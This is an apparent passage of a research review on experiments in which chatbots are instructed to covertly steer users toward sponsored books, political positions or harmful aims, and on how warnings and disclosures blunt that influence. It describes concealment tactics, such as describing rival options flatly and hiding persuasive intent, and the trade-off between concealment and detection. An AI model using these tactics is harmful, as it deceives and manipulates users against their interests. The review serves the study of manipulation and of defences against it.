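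The score of 35.1% in the labelled version may understate how many people noticed the labels, because someone who saw the word "Sponsored" might have thought the chatbot was open about its interests and so answered that it wasn't biased. The labels and warning did not significantly reduce sponsored choices, although fuller disclosures have worked better in other experiments.

The neutral chatbot's 4.4-point lead over the search page could easily be due to chance, while instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points. What the chatbot wrote about the books mattered far more than whether people used a chatbot or a search page. This counts slightly against the idea that people follow a chatbot just because they take it for a neutral adviser, though they may not have read the order of the books as advice.

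The persuading chatbots nearly always praised sponsored books in superlatives. But the tactics most closely associated with shoppers choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, followed by linking the sponsored book to the shopper's tastes. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims were rare, though the chatbots often made claims about a book's reception that nobody could check from the catalogue. The models chose their own tactics, so these associations don't prove which tactics worked. A shopper who easily spots an enthusiastic description may not notice that a rival book got one dull sentence.

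### The price of hiding

When the chatbot was instructed to hide its persuasion, people chose sponsored books about a third less often, and detection accuracy fell by roughly half. About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. Measured from that baseline, the chatbot's influence also fell by about half, from 41 percentage points to 21.

This trade-off is worse for the deployer than the one in the formal model of mild steering, where halving the tilt cut the risk of exposure to about a quarter. These shoppers could notice the sales talk within a single conversation, while users in the model can only look for a pattern across many recommendations.

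When told to hide its persuasion, the chatbot lost influence mostly because it treated the unsponsored books more fairly. Without that instruction, the persuading chatbot gave flat descriptions to unsponsored books more often than to sponsored ones, by 42 percentage points. With the instruction, the gap was 8 points, and the chatbot also made fewer appeals to the reader's own tastes. Salvi and colleagues estimate that such changes in tactics account for 57% of the fall in sponsored choices, and for over 90% once they include features of the language such as length.

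Whether a deployer should accept this trade depends on how much money it loses when a user becomes suspicious. Out of 1,000 shoppers, the undisguised chatbot would lead 205 more to choose a sponsored book than the concealed one would, and 77 more to report bias. If each sponsored sale earns the deployer \$1, concealment is more profitable only if the deployer would lose more than about \$2.70 on each of those 77 people. A shop that depends on repeat customers could easily lose that much. The figures are approximate, partly because the researchers tested the undisguised chatbot in January and the concealed one in February, with different recruits.

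At the end, participants could keep their book or take \$1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions, so people who had used a persuading chatbot valued their choices about as much as everyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by 1.2 points with the search page, where the drop was not statistically significant.

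Only about a third of participants initially kept the book, so a fall of 5 points means roughly one in seven of those who did changed their minds. The test may understate their regret, because they could exchange the book for a dollar but not for a different book.

### When shoppers knew about the seller

More people noticed the steering in an earlier experiment. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, asked 528 people in Britain to choose between two novels by Haruki Murakami. Participants first had ten minutes to chat with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, whose system prompt instructed it to favour one of the novels subtly, but not to lie.

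Participants were 36 percentage points more likely to choose a novel when the assistant favoured it than when the assistant favoured the other. Werner and colleagues conclude that about 36% of consumers would switch if the steering were reversed. They had no neutral assistant for comparison, so the effect of steering in one direction must be smaller, perhaps about 18 points. The purchase was also hypothetical.

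About 61% of participants said the assistant had tried to influence their choice. Of these, 96% correctly named the book it favoured, when guessing would have been right half the time, so nearly all of them had noticed a real preference. The researchers had told everyone that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. If the concealment claim is right, people who know this should be quicker to notice steering. But participants could earn £2 for answering correctly, and they had only two books to compare, which would have made a preference easier to spot.

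Knowing about the seller did not protect people from the steering. Even those who noticed the steering were significantly more likely to choose the favoured book. People who did not notice followed the assistant somewhat more often, but this difference could be due to chance.

Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, discuss personalised, undisclosed advertising in a chatbot's answers. They report that many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. This shows that some people can recognise the influence when asked about it, but their remarks do not measure its size.

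Current models often favour a sponsor in this way. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested put company incentives ahead of users' welfare in many situations. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines the adverts on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers. These differ from covert steering if OpenAI keeps its promise to label them and not let them affect the answers.

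### Hidden aims in everyday advice

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, asked 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to pick an everyday problem, such as one about money, privacy, health or relationships, and discuss it with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim that served its owner against the user's interests, such as encouraging the user to spend more, reveal personal details or depend on the chatbot emotionally. In others, its hidden aim was benevolent, such as recommending cheaper options, and in the rest it had none.

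Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with statements related to the hidden aim. Models with harmful aims moved these ratings about 10 points in the intended direction on a 100-point scale, while those with benevolent aims had no reliable effect. Shen and colleagues suggest that people may already have agreed with the benevolent statements, which left less room for change. Giving the model a profile of the user made little difference. When the aim was harmful, ratings moved 10.4 points with the profile and 9.7 without it.

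The participants were fairly sceptical about relying on AI for advice, so the chatbot's influence did not depend on unusually trusting users. Instructions on how to manipulate people may also be unnecessary. According to Shen and colleagues, Sabour and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots with hidden objectives shifted people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions, and that giving a chatbot only the objective worked nearly as well as also giving it explicit psychological strategies.

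### Political slant

In the bookshop, sponsorship was random and few people had a strong reason to resist a particular book. Politics is a harder test because people often hold views that conflict with the chatbot's slant. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The participants knew they were talking to an AI but not that it might be biased.

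In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, before and after asking the chatbot about them. In five of eight comparisons with the neutral chatbot, the slanted one moved opinions significantly towards its own side. In one of the other three, participants may already have agreed with the chatbot too strongly to move further. In the remaining two, even the neutral chatbot had shifted people in a liberal direction, leaving the liberal version little to add.

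In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to veterans and public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot moved about as much the other way.

Afterwards, 54% of people who had used a slanted chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. This figure covers only the slanted versions, so it does not show how many people would have said the same of a neutral one. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that people who recognised the bias were less influenced by it than those who did not.

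This result is weak evidence that noticing the bias doesn't protect people from it. Only 101 people recognised the bias, or about 25 from each party for each direction of slant. A moderate protective effect could easily go undetected in groups that small.

Fisher and colleagues also asked about bias after the conversation, when the chatbot had already affected people in different ways. Suppose noticing bias halves its influence, but people are more likely to notice it when the chatbot argues hard. If the chatbot argued twice as hard with the people who noticed, their views would shift as much as everyone else's, and noticing would appear to make no difference. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the timing problem. The timing problem also affects the finding by Werner and colleagues that steering still worked on people who noticed it.

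### Choosing what to emphasise

The slanted political chatbots did not argue in an obviously different way from the neutral one. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations. All three versions relied mostly on appeals to values, oversimplified consequences, appeals to authority and repetition. The differences in technique were close to statistically significant but did not reach it, so there may be a small difference.

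The versions differed clearly in which aspects of the issue they emphasised. The conservative chatbot wrote more about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one more about fairness and the needs of vulnerable residents. The neutral version contained about as much pushy language as the slanted ones, so watching for such language would have done little to help a user spot the slant.

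Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested framing more directly in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. Their three chatbots had the same accurate facts about American defence spending. One framed the facts to favour lower spending, another framed them to favour higher spending, and the third was neutral. Among 336 participants, views on the defence budget moved in the direction of the framing.

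About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, either keeping their original position or strengthening it. A deployer that misjudges its users' values could therefore lose influence. Wise and colleagues excluded 178 of their 514 recruits, partly because some left early or sent too few messages. People annoyed by the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out, so the results could overstate how well framing works.

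### Ordinary slant and instructed slant

Most chatbots lean politically even without instructions, so a developer might be able to leave a convenient bias in place rather than steer the chatbot covertly. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared this ordinary slant with instructed slant in an experiment with 1,523 Americans.

The researchers first measured where 43 models stood on different political topics. Participants then considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they either gave their view immediately or first talked with a chatbot for three minutes. The researchers chose models that leaned to one side on the topic, and instructed some to argue for that side and others only to stay on the subject. Another chatbot presented both sides.

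The models' ordinary slant had no detectable effect when they were not instructed to argue. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Instructed slant moved people 10.6 points further than ordinary slant did, so in this experiment the deployer's instruction mattered much more than the choice of model.

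A slant that has no effect in three minutes could still have one over years of use. The topics were also familiar, and many people already had opinions on them. Fisher and colleagues chose more obscure topics, and their supposedly neutral chatbot did seem to change opinions, but they had no group without a chatbot to confirm this.

### Writing assistants and moral judgements

A writing assistant suggests the next words of a text, so a deployer could also use it to suggest arguments for one side. The user sees the result as their own work and may never think of the assistant as giving advice. Early experiments on such suggestions include one that Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023. Fisher and colleagues describe these experiments as mixed, with some finding an influence on users and others not.

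*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent study in which biased writing assistants shifted attitudes on social issues even among people explicitly warned about the bias. If that result holds up, it is a problem for the claim that appearing impartial makes an adviser more influential, since the warning should have weakened the influence by removing that appearance.

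Teng and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Participants then discussed some of the scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and others with a chatbot that kept to non-moral matters. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

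| Scenarios | Rating before | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Chatbot avoided moral questions | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The changes lasted for two weeks. Teng and colleagues also say the changes grew stronger over that time, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken immediately after the conversation.

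The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Extreme first ratings tend to be followed by milder ones even if nothing happens in between. The average rating for the comparison scenarios stayed steady, but this doesn't rule out such a shift, because high ratings could have fallen while low ones rose. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis did rule it out. Even so, discussing the moral side of a case might soften an extreme view without any persuasion, and the comparison chatbot never discussed that side.

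They also conclude that participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence. They did not ask about this directly, but inferred it because participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. However, a person can like a chatbot and still realise that it is trying to change their mind.

### How persuasive the facts are

Two large studies from December 2025 measured how much a chatbot can change political opinions when it is told to persuade. Neither tested whether it matters that users don't know about those instructions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 issues. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written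 message by the same model, and over a third of one model's effect remained after a month.

The other study, by Lin and colleagues, found smaller effects on a choice about which most people already had firm views. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that conversations favouring Kamala Harris or Donald Trump raised support for that candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

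Both studies found that the chatbots persuaded people largely through factual claims. In the British experiments, telling the chatbots to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and worked better than telling them to use stories or moral appeals. This helps a deployer hide its aim, because an answer full of relevant facts looks like impartial advice.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that instructing newer models to use information made those from Anthropic and xAI more persuasive but made OpenAI's considerably less so. On average, the chatbots were also more persuasive than campaign adverts. They raised support for lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advert. The comparison favours the chatbots, which typically wrote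 over 600 words to each participant, while the advert lasted at most a minute.

Instructing a chatbot to supply more facts can also make it less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling another model to invent information did not make it more convincing. They are therefore mostly a risk for a deployer who wants to hide the steering, because false claims are easier to check than omissions.

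### Impartiality assumed, not varied

The share of people who noticed steering differs widely between these experiments, and the differences do not consistently correspond to what participants knew about the chatbot.

| Experiment | What participants knew beforehand | Share who reported bias or an attempt to influence them |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, undisguised persuasion | Nothing about promotion | 22% |
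| Salvi and colleagues, concealed persuasion | Nothing about promotion | 15% |
| Fisher and colleagues | Only that they would use an AI | 54% |
| Werner and colleagues | That the assistant served a seller with preferences | 61% |

On their own, the two shopping experiments seem to support the concealment claim, because the people who knew about the seller noticed steering much more often. But more than half of participants in the political experiment reported bias without any such information. People may watch for slant more carefully in politics, and Fisher and colleagues asked them directly whether the model was biased. The topic and the wording of the question could explain much of the variation in the table.

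None of these researchers told some participants that the chatbot was impartial and others that its owner had an interest, while keeping everything else the same. Most assumed that participants would treat an unlabelled chatbot as a fair source. The labelled version of the bookshop comes closest to changing that belief, but its labels showed participants which books were being promoted as well as that somebody had an interest.

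Aldahoul and colleagues asked participants how neutral they thought LLMs were and checked whether the views of those who thought them more neutral shifted more. The estimated effect of instructed slant was larger among people who saw LLMs as neutral, as the payoff claim predicts, but the estimated effect of ordinary slant was smaller among them. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

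Even a clearer pattern would have been only a correlation, which a survey could also find. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore suggest that future experiments give participants different information about a model's leanings before the conversation begins.

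## Experiments that change what people believe about the adviser

Several teams have kept an adviser the same and changed what people believe about it. Some told people only whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Others told them that the AI was biased, or what someone had instructed it to do, which comes much closer to testing the payoff claim.

### Does it help to be an AI?

If people assume a machine has nothing to gain, they should be more open to a message they think a machine wrote. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) tested this in four experiments with about 2,100 people. In each experiment, all participants read the same message arguing against their own view, but some believed an AI had written it and others believed it came from a human source.

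In two experiments on universal healthcare, participants considered ChatGPT less biased than another participant (4.14 against 4.64 on the bias scale) and than an expert (4.21 against 5.06). In the other two experiments, people were more receptive to Google's Bard than to a social media influencer on vaccination, and more receptive to Google's PaLM 2 than to an advocacy group on gun control.

This supports the payoff claim less strongly than it seems to. Influencers and advocacy groups have obvious reasons to push a view, so almost any other source might have looked good by comparison. Participants also thought ChatGPT was better informed than the expert, which could have made them more receptive whatever they believed about its motives. The experiments mostly measured how receptive people felt and found only preliminary evidence that they changed their minds.

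Researchers who focused on whether people changed their minds found no advantage for messages labeled as AI-written. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans saw an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Messages attributed to an expert AI model moved support 0.11 points more than messages with no stated author and 1.04 points less than messages attributed to a human policy expert. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only 31% of participants who saw no label guessed that an AI was the author, so the AI label gave many participants new information.

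In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 participants about a false or unsupported belief they held. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. The researchers conclude that people were persuaded by the facts, not by an impression that the AI is impartial. The comparison is slightly weakened because 21% of those told they were talking to an "expert" suspected that it was an AI.

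*Artificial Influence?*, a study of 1,690 Americans by Natasha Goel and colleagues, added a third label, which attributed the message to a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with the participant. The expert label was more persuasive than the fellow-respondent label, but the ChatGPT label was not. People who considered AI objective were not significantly more swayed by the ChatGPT label than people who didn't. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) suggests that the content of a message may matter more than who people think is delivering it.

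An AI label can even reduce an adviser's influence. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people in the United States and Britain with negative views of the Covid-19 vaccine. Of the 554 in the final sample, some discussed an unrelated topic, and the rest debated the chatbot Claude about a conspiracy theory they believed. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and this difference statistically accounts for about two thirds of the gap in persuasion.

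That calculation can't show that neutrality was the cause, because participants gave their ratings after the debate, and a partner who has just changed your mind may seem more neutral as a result. Ballot and colleagues also removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the more gullible participants in that group. But *Label Over Logic?* (2026) also found that people trusted comments more under a human label than under an AI label.

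Lu and colleagues therefore disagree with Ballot and colleagues about whether an AI seems more neutral than a human. This is partly because they chose different human sources, and a trainee social worker seems less partisan than an advocacy group. Attitudes may also have changed. Bard and PaLM 2 date from 2023, and Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences and bad publicity have since made people warier of chatbots. In both studies, however, people were more open to whichever source they thought more neutral. This fits the payoff claim, although Goel and colleagues looked for a similar link and found none.

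Across many more experiments, the label seems to make little difference. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI and human sources about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour. One result in AI's favour comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which people who believed they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's view. This is only a correlation, and agreeing with an opponent may have influenced people's guesses about whether it was an AI.

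Chatbot users usually know they are talking to an AI, so an identity label, which discloses only that the source is an AI, gives them almost no new information. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 98% of the people who saw no label said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The unlabelled group moved 12.6 points out of 100 towards the policy the chatbot was promoting, while people who saw the EU's official "AI generated" badge before the conversation and a banner throughout it moved 13.1 points. The experiment was large enough to rule out a labelling effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

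Labels can have an effect when people learn something new from them. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images in social media posts reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. But even an informative label identifying an adviser as an AI doesn't disclose who controls it or what they want from the user, which are the facts that matter most for covert steering.

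### Telling people about a bias or a motive

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed beliefs about bias directly. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

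Before the conversation, some Republicans read a notice saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and some Democrats read one saying that it leaned right. A stronger version of the notice added facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the reader was likely to dislike.

Without a notice, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder notice and by 0.86 after the stronger one, 28% less than without a notice. Among people who had firmly held the belief, the share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. People who saw the stronger notice stayed interested, writing more and arguing back more than people who saw no notice.

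Another group read a notice that AI systems can still be biased despite their makers' efforts to prevent it, without being told the direction of any bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison report that this notice reduced persuasion by only 0.03 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an intent disclosure, a notice saying what the AI has been told to persuade the user of. A card shown before the chat named the policy that the chatbot would promote and quoted its instructions, including the order not to reveal its aim. Participants could not leave the page for ten seconds, and a banner reminded them of the disclosure during the conversation. The average shift in opinion fell to 6.3 points, half of what it was without a notice, and the disclosure was estimated to reduce persuasion for all 60 policies in the experiment. Afterwards, 79% of participants remembered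 the disclosure. They estimate that, compared with the identity label, the disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.7 points across all participants and by 8.6 points among those who took it in.

A warning can work while revealing much less. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked about politics with an AI that usually argued against their position. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that LLMs can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side.

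In an experiment on housing policy, the general warning reduced the change in attitudes by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In another on 15 other political questions, it reduced the change by 3.2 points, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some participants in that experiment also learned which side the AI would take, but this gave them hardly any more protection. Combining the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48%. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole.

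This general warning worked much better than DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected notice, which is odd because neither named a side. This is probably because the undirected notice described AI as imperfect, with developers doing their best to fix it, while Orchinik and Rand told people that the AI might have a goal. The experiments also used different topics and models, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, the standard advice that a chatbot can make mistakes will do little to protect users from covert steering.

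Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, exposed the steering while it was happening. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for everyday advice. The chatbot had a hidden aim that would harm them, similar to the aims in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. Some participants used an interface that flagged manipulative passages, named the tactic and explained the hidden incentive behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants without the interface. They also rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable, so the interface affected other perceptions besides impartiality. Some of the protection probably came from having each tactic pointed out, which a simple notice about the deployer's interest would not do.

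### How much a deployer gains from going unsuspected

Dividing persuasion without a notice by persuasion with one shows how many times more influence an adviser has when people are not warned about it. For DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger notice, this is 1.20 divided by 0.86, or about 1.4. If a study reports only that a warning cut persuasion by a fraction $r$, the ratio is

$$\frac{1}{1-r},$$

so Orchinik and Rand's 48% corresponds to 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

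In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 20% of shoppers would have chosen a sponsored book by chance, so a chatbot's influence is the share above 20%. For the undisguised persuading chatbot, that was 41.2 percentage points without the warning and labels and 35.5 with them, a ratio of about 1.2.

| Experiment | What people learned | Fall in persuasion | Ratio | Plausible range of the ratio |
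|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, stronger notice | ChatGPT leans against their party | 28% | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, intent disclosure | The chatbot's aim and instructions | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 to 3.7 |
| Orchinik and Rand, both warnings | AIs can have motives to persuade | 48% | 1.9 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Salvi and colleagues, warning and labels | The chatbot promotes certain books | 14% | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 |

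The ranges come from the studies' 95% confidence intervals and standard errors. The ranges for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and for Salvi and colleagues are rough, because they leave out the uncertainty in the amount of persuasion without a notice.

The figure for Orchinik and Rand depends heavily on how they combine their results. They calculate the percentage reduction for each topic and then average the percentages. When they average the reductions in points instead, they get 2.06 points. Attitudes changed by an average of 8.42 points without a warning, so this is a reduction of only about 24%, and the ratio would be 1.3. The two methods can give very different results when attitudes barely change on some topics. If a warning cuts a 2-point shift to 1 point and a 16-point shift to 14, the average of the two percentages is 31%, but the total shift has fallen by only 17%. The 24% is also rough,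 because the two averages behind it weight the topics differently.

Another problem makes the ratios too low. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people who held a particular belief, and Orchinik and Rand's AI argued against whatever most participants had just said. Some of these people would have given a milder answer the second time without any persuasion. If opinions shift by 8 points without a warning and 4 with one, but 2 points of each shift would have happened anyway, then the AI's influence is 6 points without the warning and 2 with it, so the true ratio is 3 instead of 2. Salvi and colleagues avoid this problem because they know how often people would choose a sponsored book by chance.

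### Why the warning did less in the bookshop

Part of the difference between shopping and politics may be chance. The bookshop result is compatible with anything from no protection to a cut of about 30%, a range that includes DiGiuseppe and Robison's 28%. It is hard to reconcile with a cut of half. The comparison is also less reliable than the others, because the shoppers who saw labels and those who saw none took part in separate studies.

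Warned shoppers had little reason to resist, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average and the worst outcome was a free e-book they didn't enjoy. They were in much the same position as the user in the formal model of a single recommendation, who takes option A when A and B cost the same, even when very suspicious. People probably find it harder to give up an opinion about immigration or the death penalty than to accept a sponsored book.

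The kind of notice also differed, but the wording is unlikely to be the main reason for the different results. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue, citing earlier research on sponsored posts, that a disclosure works when it tells people about an intent they did not already know of. Shoppers have seen "Sponsored" labels many times, while few of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants can have read a chatbot's secret instructions before. But the shoppers also read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and Orchinik and Rand's warning worked without quoting any instructions.

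Party loyalty does not explain much either. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the notice had no clearly larger effect on strong partisans or on people hostile to the other party, though such loyalty could have made participants defensive. The warnings in the other two political experiments did not mention parties. Prior knowledge of a subject could still matter. Someone who has argued about rent control has objections ready, while hardly anyone has an opinion on most of the 5,495 books in a catalogue.

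The most important difference between resisting a political argument and resisting a shopping chatbot is probably effort. To resist a political argument, people only have to give the same answer as before. A shopper has to choose something, and can only find alternatives to the sponsored books by asking the same chatbot, which describes them flatly. The novel-shopping experiment by Werner and colleagues fits this explanation, since participants knew that the assistant worked for a seller and followed it anyway. Researchers could test the explanation by giving some warned shoppers an ordinary search page beside the chatbot. If effort is the reason, a company that steers purchases gains less from seeming impartial than from being the only convenient source of suggestions.

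The political results may also overstate how well warnings work. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change their mind may not want to admit that it succeeded. Choosing a book is less open to such face-saving than giving a rating on a scale. Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment did have participants decide which charity should receive \$100, but they averaged this decision with four opinion questions and do not report it separately.

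*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) offers some evidence that what people say about an adviser may not match how it affects them. The study used a chatbot that secretly adapted to users' bodily signals. When the researchers revealed this halfway through, participants' ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness dropped sharply, but their attitudes showed no matching change. However, everyone learned about the adaptation at the same point, so tiredness or practice could also have lowered the ratings.

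Politics itself doesn't seem to explain the difference in results. Smith and colleagues' participants discussed everyday problems, and disclosure protected them better than any of the notices in the political experiments protected theirs. But like those experiments, the study measured beliefs rather than purchases.

### Removing trust or adding suspicion

These experiments show that suspicion makes a persuasive AI less effective. The payoff claim is about the opposite belief, that the adviser has no stake, and testing a warning may not show how much that belief adds to the AI's persuasiveness. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's group without a notice had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics and may never have thought about whether it was neutral.

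Suppose that a chatbot shifts the opinions of unsure users by 10 points and of suspicious users by 5. An experiment that makes unsure users suspicious by warning them will show that the chatbot shifts unwarned users twice as much as warned ones. The result will be the same whether users who firmly believe that the chatbot is impartial shift by 15 points or by 10, but the difference matters to a deployer. If they shift by 15, the deployer has good reason to cultivate that belief. If they shift by 10, the deployer only needs to keep people from wondering about its motives.

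To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to raise perceived impartiality as well as lower it, for example by telling some people that outside auditors had found no hidden aims. The identity experiments by Lu and colleagues and Ballot and colleagues come closest to this because some sources seemed more neutral than others, but the sources also differed in other ways.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result has a similar gap, because even the people who saw no notice knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot. Users of a general-purpose chatbot get no such hint, so learning about a hidden instruction might shock them more. On the other hand, the disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, which is a further reason to distrust it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the two revelations together, so they can't say how much each contributed.

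DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot gave truthful arguments for a view that most economists share, and it was not working for a client or promoting its maker's interests. The 28% is therefore the influence that a fairly honest adviser lost when people came to see it as biased, which left them further from the expert view. The study's notices attributed the bias mainly to training data, and adding Altman's politics made little difference. This suggests that people discounted the chatbot because they thought it leaned the wrong way, whether or not anybody stood to gain.

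None of the studies of motive included an unsteered chatbot, so they fill only the lower row of the four-cell table. This matters less for opinions than it would for purchases. Aldahoul and colleagues found that politically slanted models had no detectable effect on opinions unless they were instructed to argue. If an unsteered chatbot wouldn't change opinions with or without a warning, then any effect that a warning removes must come from the steering. On that reasoning, the political experiments support a limited version of the payoff claim, that steering works better on people who haven't been given a reason to suspect it.

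### Did people notice more?

There is less direct evidence on the concealment claim. The experiments by Lu and colleagues come closest to testing it, because participants judged how far the source was trying to persuade them. They rated the same healthcare message 5.26 for persuasive intent when they thought ChatGPT had written it and 6.54 when they thought an expert had. The gap was smaller when the human author was supposedly another participant (5.17 against 5.59). People can therefore see less persuasive intent in the same words when they think an AI wrote them. Zakary Tormala explains in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that the team expected this because people believe AI "has no persuasive intent".

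In Ballot and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants felt more pressure from the partner they knew to be an AI. They agreed more, for example, that it had tried to force its opinion on them. The advantage that Lu and colleagues found may therefore depend on the topic or the human source, or may have faded since 2023.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants afterwards what they had noticed. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7. The first three rows are adjusted for people's initial opinion of the policy.

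| What participants agreed with | No notice | Identity label | Intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot was trying to persuade me (average of three questions) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| The chatbot tried to manipulate me | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| I looked for flaws and counter-arguments (average of three questions) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| I feel deceived by the chatbot | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The intent disclosure raised all four. People who saw it were also more likely to disagree openly with the chatbot. About 15.5% did so at least once, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice.

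The card had already told people that the chatbot would try to change their opinion and how, so this does not show that they became better at detecting steering. The bookshop labels raise the same difficulty, since they pointed out the sponsored books. People's answers about the chatbot changed surprisingly little. Even those who had seen its instructions tended to disagree that it had tried to manipulate them. People who had seen no notice already leaned towards saying that it was trying to persuade them, perhaps because they knew about the campaign or because the chatbot argued so openly for one side.

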